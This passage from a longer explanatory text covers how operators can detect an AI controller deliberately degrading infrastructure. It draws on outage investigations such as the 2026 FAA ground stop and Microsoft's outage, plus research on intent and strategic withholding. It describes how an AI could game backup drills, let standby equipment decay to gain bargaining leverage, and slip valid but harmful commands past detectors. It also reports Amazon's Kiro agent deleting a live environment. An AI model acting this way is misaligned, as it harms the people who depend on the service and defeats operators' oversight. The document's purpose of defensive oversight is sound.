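The result assumes that messages between sound controllers arrive, and that recipients can identify the sender and detect a missing message. It also assumes that a controller can misreport the messages it received. If every message carries an unforgeable signature, C can't invent a message from A, and three controllers are enough to tolerate one fault. If the controllers send their answers to a single trusted voting device, 2f + 1 controllers are enough to tolerate f faults, because a faulty controller can no longer send different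 answers to different controllers. The operator then has to protect the voting device from the AI and plan for the device's failure.

The most important assumption for AI controllers is the limit on the number of faults. Four controllers can tolerate one fault, but if they all run the same model, a flaw in that model counts as four. The controllers can also agree on a wrong reading if the tank's gauge is stuck, because A will pass that reading on even when A itself is working properly.

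### Testing a backup that rarely runs

Backup pumps and manual control rooms are another kind of redundancy, and under the bargaining hypothesis, an AI would have the most reason to neglect this part of the network. If these backups deteriorate, the daily failure count doesn't rise until somebody needs them.

The rule of 300 failure-free trials also applies to standby equipment. Showing with 95% confidence that a pump fails to start less than 1% of the time takes 299 starts without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. That means almost 25 years of monthly tests or nearly six years of weekly ones. If one start fails, the requirement rises to 473 starts. Operators can get there sooner by pooling the results of many similar pumps, but the pooled rate is weak evidence about any particular pump.

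Serious neglect is much easier to find. A dead pump fails its first test. If a pump fails one start in five, a year of monthly tests has a 93% chance of exposing the problem. If it fails one start in 20, the chance is 46%.

All of this assumes the tests are a fair sample of the times when somebody might need the pump. If the AI schedules them, it can have the pump repaired the day before each test and let it fail again the day after. The pump would then pass 299 tests in a row even though it was out of order for most of those 25 years. The AI could also schedule tests only in cool weather, or keep choosing a pump it knows is working.

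An AI can make a backup less reliable without cheating in any single test, by lengthening the gaps between tests. Suppose a standby pump fails unnoticed once every 1,000 days on average, and staff repair it as soon as a test reveals the fault. Testing every 30 days leaves the pump out of order about 1.5% of the time, while testing every 180 days raises that to about 8.5%. An AI could recommend the longer interval to save wear and labour, as a human manager might.

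The remedy is unannounced drills that the AI has no part in choosing. Each morning, a computer outside its reach could give every standby pump a one-in-30 chance of being tested, independent of earlier draws, as in the random audits. The pump should carry a full load for several hours, since a worn one may start and then overheat. A human duty manager needs to be able to cancel a drill that would endanger the supply, but should record each cancellation. If cancellations cluster on hot days, the backup has no test record for the conditions in which the network would need it.

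### Backlogs and manual skill

Between drills, the maintenance backlog is the best early sign. Suppose 15% of overdue jobs were on backup equipment before the AI took over. If the network now has 60 overdue jobs, about nine should be on backups. If 21 are, the difference is probably not chance, unless many of those jobs are waiting for the same part. The AI may be favouring equipment that counts towards its targets, or it may be deliberately letting the backups decay. People also tend to postpone work on machines that nobody is using, so the operator needs the percentage from before the handover for comparison.

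The age of the overdue jobs matters as well as their number. An AI could keep the total steady by finishing easy jobs promptly and leaving a few critical ones for years. It could also prevent jobs from showing as overdue by cancelling them or lengthening the intervals between them. It is safer to measure the backlog against the manufacturers' schedule than against the AI's.

Staff lose practice too, and the operator can measure how much by having them run the network by hand. If twelve people each need one manual shift every three months, they need 48 shifts a year, or nearly one a week. The operator can start with one district and record how long the staff take to take over and how many jobs fail. At the example network's usual pace, one eight-hour shift is enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate. The AI must not help during the drill, and its forecasts should be unavailable, because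 a manual control room that depends on them isn't an alternative to the AI.

These shifts measure *B*, the value of the operator's best alternative in the bargaining calculation. They also restore it by giving staff the practice they were losing. A decline in *B* doesn't show that the AI caused it, but the operator can reverse the decline without knowing whether it did.

### The Iberian blackout

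A backup can also be a service that other companies owe the network. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. People and conventional automation ran the system, and the investigators' published conclusions don't blame sabotage or AI. A service that many plants were supposed to provide fell short, and the parties disagreed about who had owed it.

The service was voltage control. Power plants can raise or lower the voltage around them by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel on the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's final report of March 2026, which found many interacting causes, including oscillations and gaps in the control of voltage and reactive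 power. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, the report calls "the non-effectiveness of voltage control" in Spain the key phenomenon.

According to pv magazine, several conventional plants delivered less than 75% of the reactive power that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, requested at critical moments. Many plants had instructions to help, which should have provided redundancy. But Red Eléctrica had no live measure of the gap between what the system required and what the plants supplied, so it couldn't tell how much redundancy it actually had.

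Most wind and solar plants, by contrast, ran at a fixed power factor, according to a presentation by EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the electricity industry. This setting ties a plant's reactive power to its output, so the plant cannot respond to the voltage. EPRI added that Spain had for many years required these plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used the capability. In response to the panel's earlier factual report, three industry associations said that renewable plants had not been legally allowed to take part in voltage control, pv Europe reported. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

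Both accounts can be true, because a plant can be required to have equipment that the rules don't let it use. In that case, it didn't break the rules by failing to control the voltage. The shortfall at the conventional plants is more serious, because Red Eléctrica had asked for a specific amount and didn't get it. But the record of power requested and delivered would look the same whether the cause was a worn component, a wrong setting or a decision to save money.

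The plants were also vulnerable to the same rise in voltage, so having many of them gave little protection. As the voltage rose, some disconnected to protect their equipment, a number of them before it reached the level at which the rules allowed this. The disconnections raised the voltage further, which caused more disconnections. About 727 MW of solar power was lost in the Badajoz region, another 928 MW across five provinces within the next two seconds, and more than 2.5 GW in all.

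The panel couldn't explain every disconnection. pv magazine reports that several plant owners said they had no fault records from before the blackout, and that local network companies had no actual production data for the smallest generators, mostly rooftop solar. Two manufacturers of inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, volunteered totals from their own equipment. The panel recommended standard rules for collecting such data so that future investigators have complete records.

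## Tracing a failure to its technical cause

The investigators of the Iberian blackout couldn't explain every disconnection, partly because several plant owners had no fault records. An operator whose own service has got worse depends on records in the same way. Before anybody can judge purpose, somebody has to establish which component went wrong and how, and the work goes best in this order:

1. Preserve the logs. Copy the controller's commands, the network traffic, the sensor readings and the software versions before anyone restarts a machine, because a restart can erase what was in its memory. If the controlling AI can edit any of these records, take that permission away first.
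2. Fix the timeline. Put every record on one clock. If two machines' clocks differ by two minutes, an effect can appear to come before its cause.
3. Locate the first abnormal component. The one with the most alarms is often only the one that many others depend on.
4. List recent changes, including new parts, settings, suppliers and patterns of demand. The list has to go back months, since a fault can lie dormant.
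5. Reproduce the failure on a copy of the system, then remove the suspected cause and check that the failure stops.
6. Ask whether the mechanism explains the whole effect, including its size, its timing and the places that escaped.

It is easy to stop before the last step. Suppose engineers in the example network, where daily failures have gone from 100 to 110, find a bug that causes four of them. The bug is real and they should fix it, but six extra failures a day still have no explanation. (Legal duties to report an outage may apply long before the six steps are complete.)

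### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On a Friday afternoon in November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country because air traffic controllers' radio and radar feeds had become unreliable. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, the trouble started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and spread across 17 of the 22 centres that handle en-route aircraft. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day but said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

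An AI system was an obvious possible cause, because three days earlier the FAA had extended SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to the whole country. According to NewsChannel 5, SMART combines 200 data streams on weather, flight paths and staffing to predict congestion. A team near Washington sends its recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers to consider. House Democrats had already asked for an audit of the software in October, partly because they feared it might invent safety-critical information.

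Officials ruled out both AI and an attack very early. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on the day of the failure that nothing linked it to SMART. On 14 November, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a briefing that investigators had "zero evidence" of foul play or AI involvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). They were still trying to identify the defective equipment. A one-day search that hasn't yet found the cause is weak evidence against any particular explanation.

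The better evidence came from locating the source. The FAA said its network had received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators traced the surge to two possible sites, a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas (Scribner, 2026, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*). L3Harris Technologies, the contractor that owns and runs the network, blocked traffic from both sites, and the network stabilised. This is close to the removal test in the fifth step, but blocking both sites doesn't show which of them the surge came from.

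Both had new routers, the devices that direct traffic across a network. L3Harris had replaced the one in Amarillo three weeks earlier, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026), and was installing the one in El Dorado on the day of the failure. So at least three recent changes were possible causes, and SMART was not the most recent.

### Competing accounts of one router

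On 1 December, Bedford gave a House subcommittee a preliminary root cause, quoted at length in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, he again had difficulty because a fault in the main fibre-optic line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with signalling messages.

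L3Harris had published its own explanation the evening before. It said the investigation had "revealed an incompatibility between two different types of network routers", that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and that this triggered the flood. The company has asked the router's manufacturer for a software modification.

The equipment makers disagree with that emphasis. Juniper Networks made the new routers and Cisco the old ones. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a postmortem in which Cisco blames L3Harris for putting Juniper routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, when they belong nearer its centre. Cisco says the two types can work together if the installer integrates them properly. Hewlett Packard Enterprise,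 which owns Juniper, says its device did what the contractor configured it to do. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also blames the vendor, and he wants $50 billion from Congress, partly to replace L3Harris's network sooner. Each party mostly blames somebody else, though Bedford said he took full responsibility and Duffy accepted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better.

AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation disrupted the entire network when 68 earlier ones had gone without incident. Incompatibility alone doesn't explain the difference well if the earlier routers also had to work alongside Cisco's. Bedford's account explains it better, because the other sites may not have had a damaged fibre line. The 68 successes also give limited reassurance about the remaining installations. If one installation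 in 50 met the same conditions, 68 in a row would still go smoothly about a quarter of the time (0.98⁶⁸). At that rate, the full conversion of more than 3,600 routers would meet those conditions about 72 times.

A router problem had already caused a smaller FAA network failure in 2009, although an airline analyst, Robert Mann, called it "just not plausible" that a single router could take down a national network (The New Republic's *Trump Demands More Money to Fix Flight Issues*). The 2009 failure delayed 820 flights, and the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router that a technician from L3Harris's predecessor had misconfigured. The timing also has an ordinary explanation. Asked why anyone was doing the work on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy said his department had thought of El Dorado as a remote site with little or no effect on national airspace (KSL's *Duffy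 says better oversight of contractors needed*).

The most convincing test would be to rebuild the El Dorado connection on a separate network, with both types of router and a damaged fibre line. If the flood starts, engineers can repair the line and see whether the flood stops, then damage the line again and switch off the broadcasting feature. This would show whether the flood needs both conditions or only one.

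### Who has the logs

On 2 December, Duffy told senators that L3Harris had refused to hand over the network logs from the day of the failure. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that agency officials had begun reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. These statements could both be accurate if officials could read the logs on the company's premises but not take them away. A utility whose vendor runs the controlling AI could have the same problem, so the contract should require the vendor to provide a live copy of the raw logs, stored on the utility's own machines.

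Bedford also told reporters that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. In his testimony he said the technician didn't realise the line had a fault, which would make this an honest mistake rather than a knowing risk. That is probably right, but without an interview he must have inferred it or relied on somebody else's report.

### What cleared SMART

Four pieces of evidence clear SMART, and together they are much stronger than the early denials. The FAA traced the flood to router sites. The recovery steps it described involved those sites and the routers' broadcasting feature, not SMART. Bedford's mechanism produces the flood without an AI. And SMART advises people, so a bad recommendation might have misdirected aircraft but wouldn't have made a router in Arkansas flood the network.

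SMART's data feeds may still have added load and left the network less able to absorb a flood, and this weaker version of the suspicion is harder to dismiss. Traffic records from before and after 10 November could test it. Air Space Intelligence, which developed SMART, has said that neither its products nor their "integration with FAA and ATC" caused the ground stop, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

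The failure is still under investigation, and the root cause identified so far is preliminary. Amarillo's part is unclear because the accounts given to Congress concentrate on El Dorado. Duffy has asked the inspector general to investigate how L3Harris managed the network and whether it misrepresented facts, and to audit the FAA's oversight. His department's own review had raised questions about the pre-installation testing, the installation work and the monitoring of the network, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

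### A defect dormant since July

The day before the ground stop, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft says the active impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, and declared the incident resolved early on 14 November.

The cause went back to July, when Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that handle incoming connections. The fix had a defect that could cause lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, and contention means many tasks are waiting for the same lock. The waiting tasks used up processing power and memory until the servers stopped responding.

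For more than three months nothing happened. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* describes the other conditions in Microsoft's report of 20 November. At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams traffic to switch automatically to a gateway that Exchange Online, the email service, also used. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. About 15 hours later, North American demand peaked and servers began to fail. The system redirected their traffic to other servers, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive.

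Somebody looking for a plan could find one here. A change labelled as a fix spreads worldwide, lies dormant, and then disables the service at the busiest time of day while a seventh of the capacity is missing. But Microsoft's reports contain several details that fit an accident better:

- There is a specific reason why testing missed the defect. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary, explained that contention is worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while the load tests mostly used weaker ones and different traffic (ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026)). Other engineers at the company can check this.
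- The triggering conditions had separate causes. The Teams switch was an automatic response to a routing problem, and Microsoft says the missing capacity would have done no harm alone.
- Removing the suspected cause helped. At 7:20 UTC on 13 November, engineers began reversing the July change on part of the system, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), and the active impact ended about nine hours later.

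Rare combinations are also less surprising than they seem afterwards. Suppose a traffic switch of this kind happens on 2% of days and a capacity gap on 10%, independently. They coincide on 0.2% of days, or one day in 500. If a company has 20 dormant defects, each with its own equally rare trigger, one of them will cause an outage every 25 days on average. These figures are invented, but a company as large as Microsoft surely has more than one dormant defect. Investigators look back only at the combination that occurred.

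Microsoft also said that it found no sign of malicious activity, and that neither a cyberattack nor AI tools caused the outage. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't strictly rule out a programmer who planted the defect and left the timing to chance. On 16 November Lamanna attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day, while the later report describes routine operations during the deployment of a new version. Both may describe the same event. It matters whether they do, because missing capacity is the condition an insider could most easily arrange. A controlling AI that scheduled both maintenance and traffic switches could make such conditions coincide without writing any code, and each log entry would look routine.

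A separate containment mechanism should have stopped the failure from spreading around the world, but it also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). The four conditions don't explain that spread either, so an investigator who stopped at the July defect would have left the mechanism broken.

Microsoft was slow to find the cause, even with full access to its own systems. The company took three hours to establish that the problem was the number of unavailable servers rather than a spike in traffic. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats. Amanda Silver, a vice-president, wrote in an internal memo that the diagnostic data was scattered across tracking systems, which made it difficult to keep a shared record of hypotheses and decisions.

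### The Homeland Security Secretary's theory

Five outages made the news between 12 and 16 November. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) lists Microsoft, the FAA, Workday, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. On 16 November, Mullin said on Fox News that AI might be responsible.

Mullin got the theory from a conversation earlier that day with "one guy that's very smart with tech", whom he would not name (IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026)). It was that programs able to write and repair their own code set off chains of changes that overwhelm older systems not built for that speed. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense to me". Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) points out that he named no program and offered no technical evidence. He also said he was 98% certain that the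 country was not seeing a cyberattack, but he didn't explain how he had arrived at that figure, and it doesn't measure how likely the AI theory is. He said CISA had told him that the incidents were individually unrelated.

The organisations gave separate explanations. The FAA cited its routers, and Microsoft cited the July defect. JPMorgan Chase told the political site Townhall that a software bug had caused its disruption, which affected only other banks processing transactions with it (*Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack*, 2026).

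If the theory were right, investigators should find that an AI program made a change shortly before each failure. In the FAA's case, they found a change made by a technician working on a router. For Microsoft, they would need to check the record of who or what wrote the July fix, because a denial that AI tools caused the outage may not rule out that a programmer used one to write the fix. Even if AI did help write it, the defect would still be an ordinary failure unless there were some sign that the harm served a purpose.

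### The Kiro outage

In an earlier case, an AI agent reportedly did take the damaging action. In December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody had to approve the changes. A senior employee described this outage and a second one, involving another Amazon AI tool, as "small but entirely foreseeable".

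Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one region. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

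The two accounts mostly agree about what happened and disagree about what to call the cause. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the excessive permission was a dormant fault, and the decision to delete the environment turned it into a failure. Correct permissions would presumably have blocked the deletion, and a cautious engineer might have done no harm even with the excessive permission. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but it is more useful for an operator to know how often people and AI tools make it when they have the same permissions. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has not released figures that outsiders could use to check.

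Neither account suggests deliberate degradation. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent meant to delete the environment to complete a task, and the outage was a side effect. For the technical investigation, the agent's reasons matter less than the record of the command, the permission that allowed it and the missing approval.

Later events at Amazon show why investigators should keep every draft of that record. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an internal document from March 2026 that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was for. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it.

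### Comparing computer logs with physical measurements

In each of these cases, investigators could start from a recent change or a witness. Without either, engineers can compare different kinds of data to work out whether broken equipment or a network intruder caused a disturbance.

One method suits distributed energy systems, in which a company controls many small generators and batteries over a network. Software aligns the computer logs and electrical measurements by time and examines them together in short windows. It looks in the logs for signs such as failed logins, unfamiliar addresses and unusual commands, and tracks the equipment's voltage, current and frequency. A short circuit shows up only in the electrical measurements, and password guessing only in the logs. If an unfamiliar address sends a disconnect command and 50 solar units drop out a second later, both the logs and the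 measurements are abnormal, and the order of events points to an attack, which the measurements alone could not distinguish from a blown fuse.

To test such a method, researchers need to stage faults and attacks at known times, develop the software on some of the runs and score it on the others. They should also score it with the logs alone and with the measurements alone, to learn what combining them adds. The hardest and most useful runs have an attack and a fault at the same time, or a type of fault that was missing from the development data. Software that labels everything unfamiliar as an attack would fail on these runs, even though it would do well on an easier test.

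### Detectors at both ends

The other method puts one detector beside the controller and another beside the plant. Each detector uses a model to predict the next reading from the command at its end, then compares the prediction with the reading there. An intruder between the two can alter the commands sent to the plant, the readings sent back, or both.

In the table, a district needs 100 litres of water a second, and the model predicts that a healthy pump will deliver the commanded flow. The last two columns give the gap between prediction and reading at each end.

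| Situation | Command sent | Command at pump | Actual flow | Reading at controller | Controller's gap | Plant's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn pump | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Intruder alters the command | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Intruder alters the reading | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Intruder alters both | 100 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
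| AI asks for too little | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

A worn pump produces a gap at both ends, while tampering with one message produces a gap only at the controller. If the intruder alters both messages, neither detector finds a gap, so the detectors also have to compare the commands they recorded, over a link that the intruder doesn't control. One will have recorded 100 and the other 80. This mismatch shows only that something changed the message on the way, which a faulty network card could also do.

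Real readings are noisy, so confirming a small gap takes many readings, as with the watermark signal. More readings don't help if the model is wrong. A model error of 1 litre a second would produce a permanent gap at both ends and look like a worn pump.

The last row of the table is the relevant one for a controlling AI, which has permission to send commands and so doesn't need to alter anyone else's. Both detectors find that the pump followed the command exactly, and the commands recorded at the two ends match. Joint analysis of logs and measurements has the same weakness, because the AI uses its own login, its usual address and a valid command. Strategic neglect would be even more misleading, because omissions don't show in the logs. When the pump wears out, only the measurements are abnormal. Both methods would correctly report a worn pump, and the operator might then close the case as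 an ordinary fault.

Both methods still help rule out an intruder. To find out whether a valid command was a bad one, the operator has to compare it with what the district needed, using the demand forecast and readings that the AI had at the time. This is a reason to preserve the AI's inputs along with its commands. Investigators can then give the same inputs to a stored copy of the controller, or to a different controller, and see whether it also commands 80. If it does, the inputs may be at fault. If it commands 100, they still have to judge why the AI chose 80.

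## Judging whether a degradation was intended

An AI that commands 80 litres a second when the district needs 100 may be working from a bad forecast or a badly chosen target, or it may be causing the shortage deliberately because the shortage is useful to it. The pump and the network look the same in each case, so investigators have to ask what the AI would have done if the shortage had been of no use to it.

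### A counterfactual definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action, had it been certain to cause the same outcome, would have suited the agent just as well. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended the payout, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He knew he would destroy the car but didn't intend to, because he would still have lit the fire if something else were going to destroy it.

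As a condition on what each option is worth to the agent, this reads:

value of the action taken ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

Suppose that postponing the pump overhaul earns the AI 3 points for extra pumping hours, and that a breakdown earns it nothing. Even if the pump were certain to break down, postponing would still be worth 3 points and overhauling 0, so the AI would postpone for the extra hours, with the breakdown as a by-product.

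Now suppose the breakdown is worth another 10 points to the AI because the operator will depend on it more. Postponing is then worth 13. Overhauling would be worth only 10 even if the breakdown were guaranteed, so a test of the breakdown alone would find that the AI didn't intend it. Ward and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if all of them were guaranteed. Here the set contains both the pumping hours and the breakdown, so the AI intended both. If an operator removes one suspected gain and the AI's choice doesn't change, the AI may still have intended that gain if another remains.

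Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use an old example from philosophy in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him that way. Similarly, an AI that has no information about which pump supplies the hospital can't have intended to cut off the hospital.

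The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money knows that the passengers will die, and the law may hold that he intended their deaths indirectly. Under this narrower definition, a controller that knowingly leaves a district without water to protect its efficiency score hasn't deliberately degraded the service, although most operators would still want to replace it.

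### Varying what the system stands to gain

Observers can't see an AI's values directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which observers guarantee the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. They apply it to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there.

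They also told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. The apple is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 didn't stop at just any mention of fruit.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the system always makes the best choice for its goals, no matter what observers change, and switches only when switching makes it strictly better off. Real systems only approximate this, and the test can both find intent where there was none and miss intent that was there.

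The test produced a false positive, or at least a doubtful one, with GPT-4. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. On either explanation, the added sentence fixed the outcome but also changed how GPT-4 understood or weighed the request.

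False negatives are possible because an AI whose training rewarded letting backups decay might go on neglecting them when it no longer has anything to gain. Testing the AI in deployment would then show no response to changed incentives, and only an investigation of its training could reveal the reason.

For a utility that suspects its AI of neglecting manual control rooms to gain bargaining power, the test might go as follows:

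1. Write down the supposed gain, such as wider permissions for the AI wherever manual control is in poor condition.
2. Choose half of the districts at random. Fix the AI's permissions there for six months, whatever happens to the control rooms, and put this in its instructions.
3. In the other half, add a notice of similar length and tone that leaves the gain in place.
4. Keep the load, the repair crews and the budget for parts as similar as possible.
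5. Have somebody who doesn't know which districts are which count the upkeep jobs left undone, and then get those jobs done, so that the experiment doesn't ruin the backups.

If the AI skips 8% of these jobs where it stands to gain and 5% where it doesn't, about 830 jobs in each group are enough to detect the difference with 80% power and the usual 5% false alarm rate. Jobs in the same district tend to go undone together, so the number needed is probably higher.

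Neglect that fell only in the districts where the gain has disappeared would be good evidence of intent, because a worn part or a bad forecast gives no reason to expect that pattern. Not finding the pattern would be weaker evidence of innocence, because the AI may have had something else to gain, or may have treated the promise about its permissions as unreliable.

### Power plants that failed at the right time

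Electricity markets provide a rough version of this test, applied to companies. A company that owns several generating units can sometimes earn more by shutting one down, because the shortage raises the price of what the others produce. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk (2014), in *Strategic withholding through production failures*, give the example of a company with ten units of 100 MW each. At a price of €36 per megawatt-hour, it earns €36,000 an hour. With one unit shut down, it earns the same at €40 and more at any higher price. (The example leaves out generating costs; including them would make a shutdown even more attractive.) In their Swedish data, the price typically moved by about €5.50 from one day to the next, so a €4 rise would not be unusual. Calling the shutdown a breakdown also helps the company, because it can always cite a technical reason.

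The best-known case is California, where wholesale electricity prices in the summer of 2000 were nearly 500% higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999. The economists Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn estimated what a competitive market would have charged, given demand, the cost of gas and emission permits, and the power available from other states. Actual prices were far higher. They also found that, in high-price hours, generators held back power they could have sold at a profit. Scott Harvey and William Hogan objected that such gaps might reflect outages and operating limits missing from the public data.

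That dispute is hard to settle from totals, and inspecting the plants didn't settle it either. In February 2001, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reported finding no evidence that companies had timed outages to raise prices. A few months later the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, judged that the study had not been thorough enough to support this conclusion. An old power plant nearly always has something that needs fixing, so a leaking tube found by an inspector may be a real fault but not the reason the plant stopped that day.

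Recorded phone calls did show why some plants shut down. In June 2000 a trader at Reliant, a power company, told a colleague: "We decided the prices were too low... so we shut down." In January 2001 a trader at Enron asked an operator at a Las Vegas plant to get "a little creative" and find a reason to shut down. The plant went out of service on a day of rolling blackouts in California. Both cases meet the counterfactual definition because the gain explains the action, and neither trader mentions a fault that would have stopped the plant anyway. The calls prove intent only at particular plants on particular days, not what share of California's outages in the summer of 2000 were false.

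### Reported failures and the price of power in Sweden

The Nordic electricity market has better statistics on outages, but no confessions that any were deliberate. Companies there must publish a message whenever an outage exceeds 100 MW and lasts more than an hour. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk collected the messages about unplanned failures affecting Sweden in 2011 and 2012. Of the 1,327 messages published over those 731 days, 464 announced a new failure and 863 updated an old one.

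If failures are purely technical, the electricity price shouldn't affect how many failures companies report. But a simple comparison of the two could mislead, because a long outage can push the price up. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk therefore used the temperature to predict each day's price, since Swedes heat their homes with electricity, and tested whether reported failures followed the predicted price. They excluded failure messages that blamed the weather.

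They expected an effect mainly for oil and gas plants, because these are expensive to run and so withdrawing them costs little. In the table of their results, an estimate of 0.16 means that a 1% higher price was associated with a 0.16% rise in the daily number of messages plus one. They added one because many days had no messages.

| Type of plant | Failure messages | Estimated effect of price |
|---|---|---|
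| Hydro | 618 | None detectable |
| Nuclear | 341 | None detectable |
| Gas | 99 | 0.13 |
| Oil | 75 | 0.16 |

Adding one to the count makes the oil figure look smaller than it is. Oil plants sent only about one message every ten days, so a 0.16% rise in the count plus one is roughly a 1.7% rise in messages. The later version of the study, *Strategic Withholding through Production Failures* (Fogelberg and Lazarczyk, 2019), used rainfall and snow as well as temperature, because reservoirs supply much of the region's power. Its executive summary reports that each extra euro raised the number of failures by 5.2% for gas and 6.3% for oil, so a rise of €15 would nearly double the number of oil messages.

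In the 2014 version, the price had a larger effect on updates than on new failures, especially for gas, where the estimates were 0.11 and 0.06. This suggests that some companies had real breakdowns and then took longer to repair them when prices were high. For an operator, that would mean checking how long repairs take as well as how often things fail. (Updates are an imperfect measure of duration, because a company might also write more of them when traders are paying closer attention.)

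The most serious rival explanation is that plants run harder when power is expensive. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk raise this possibility and use temperature partly to address it. Temperature can't fully address it, because cold weather both raises the price and brings oil and gas plants into use, and an idle plant has little chance to break down. The heating season made up 46% of the days in the sample but 75% of the oil messages. The study controls for total production, in broad bands, but not for how long each type of plant ran. Nuclear and hydro plants, which run in all seasons, would show no effect under either explanation.

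The results also depend on the temperature step. Without it, the estimates for oil and gas fall to about 0.06, and the effect for all plants together disappears.

Comparing companies with different incentives would be more convincing. The owner of a single oil plant loses money when it stops, while a company that also owns several nuclear reactors may gain when its oil plant stops, yet both oil plants run harder in the cold. Bergler, Heim and Hüschelrath (2016), in *Strategic capacity withholding through failures in the German-Austrian electricity market*, came closer by separating failures that could be strategic from the rest. They found that high prices went with more lost capacity only among the potentially strategic failures. This finding is less convincing if the two groups differ in anything besides incentive. Stålhök and Örnéus (2023), in a student thesis on wind power and reported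 failures in Sweden, call the earlier evidence partial, which seems fair.

Even a convincing result of this kind is weak evidence about any one failure. Suppose a €15 price rise doubles the number of reported oil failures, and companies invented all the additional ones. Half the failures reported on expensive days would be false, so without further evidence a regulator could do no better than chance at judging whether a particular one was real.

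### The nurse and the one in 342 million

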